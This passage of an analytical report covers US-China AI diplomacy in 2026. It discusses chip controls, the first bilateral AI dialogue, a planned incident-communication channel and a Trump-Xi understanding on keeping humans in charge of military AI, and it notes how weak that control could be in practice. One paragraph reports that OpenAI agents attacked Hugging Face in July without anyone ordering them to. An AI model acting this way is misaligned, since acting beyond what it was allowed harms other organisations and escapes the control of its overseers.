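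Controls can also become a grievance that makes talks harder. The American rule on rented computing appeared on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi still greeted Trump at the airport, and the leaders promised more cooperation on AI, though the dispute may have reduced what either side was willing to offer.

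### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The July talks in Chengdu produced no firm commitments. In September the two governments held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led it. Including AI in trade talks makes it easier to exchange concessions on chips, tariffs and minerals, but it also means that a trade dispute could interrupt work on safety.

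At their summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares it to a nuclear hotline. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the governments did not announce when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what they would tell each other. On 11 November, Bessent still listed a channel for risk warnings among the things he hoped to achieve in Shenzhen, along with an exchange of standards for testing models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026).

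Such a channel could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to. If they had attacked a Chinese power company instead, Beijing might have mistaken the attack for an American military operation. A quick call could have prevented retaliation, if Beijing had believed the explanation.

Trump and Xi reached an understanding about military AI at their Shenzhen meeting on 19 November. Bessent announced the next day that both presidents wanted humans involved in all military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military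 SI*. China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control, but no limits on military systems.

Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither the United States nor China has explained how the understanding would work. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm every strike. An officer who approves a thousand targets in advance has little control over any of them. Neither country could easily check what the other does, because engineers can remove a request for human approval by changing the software.

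The understanding goes further than the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it does not slow AI development in either country. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition". Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, but he opposed any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". These agreements are poor evidence that the two governments would accept a pause, although working together on smaller matters could give them practice at cooperating.

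The next AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri calls for the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. They could probably agree on this more easily than on a pause, since each could publish its requirements without opening its laboratories to the other. Such rules would not cover models that a laboratory kept for its own research, where a secret advance would be most likely to begin.
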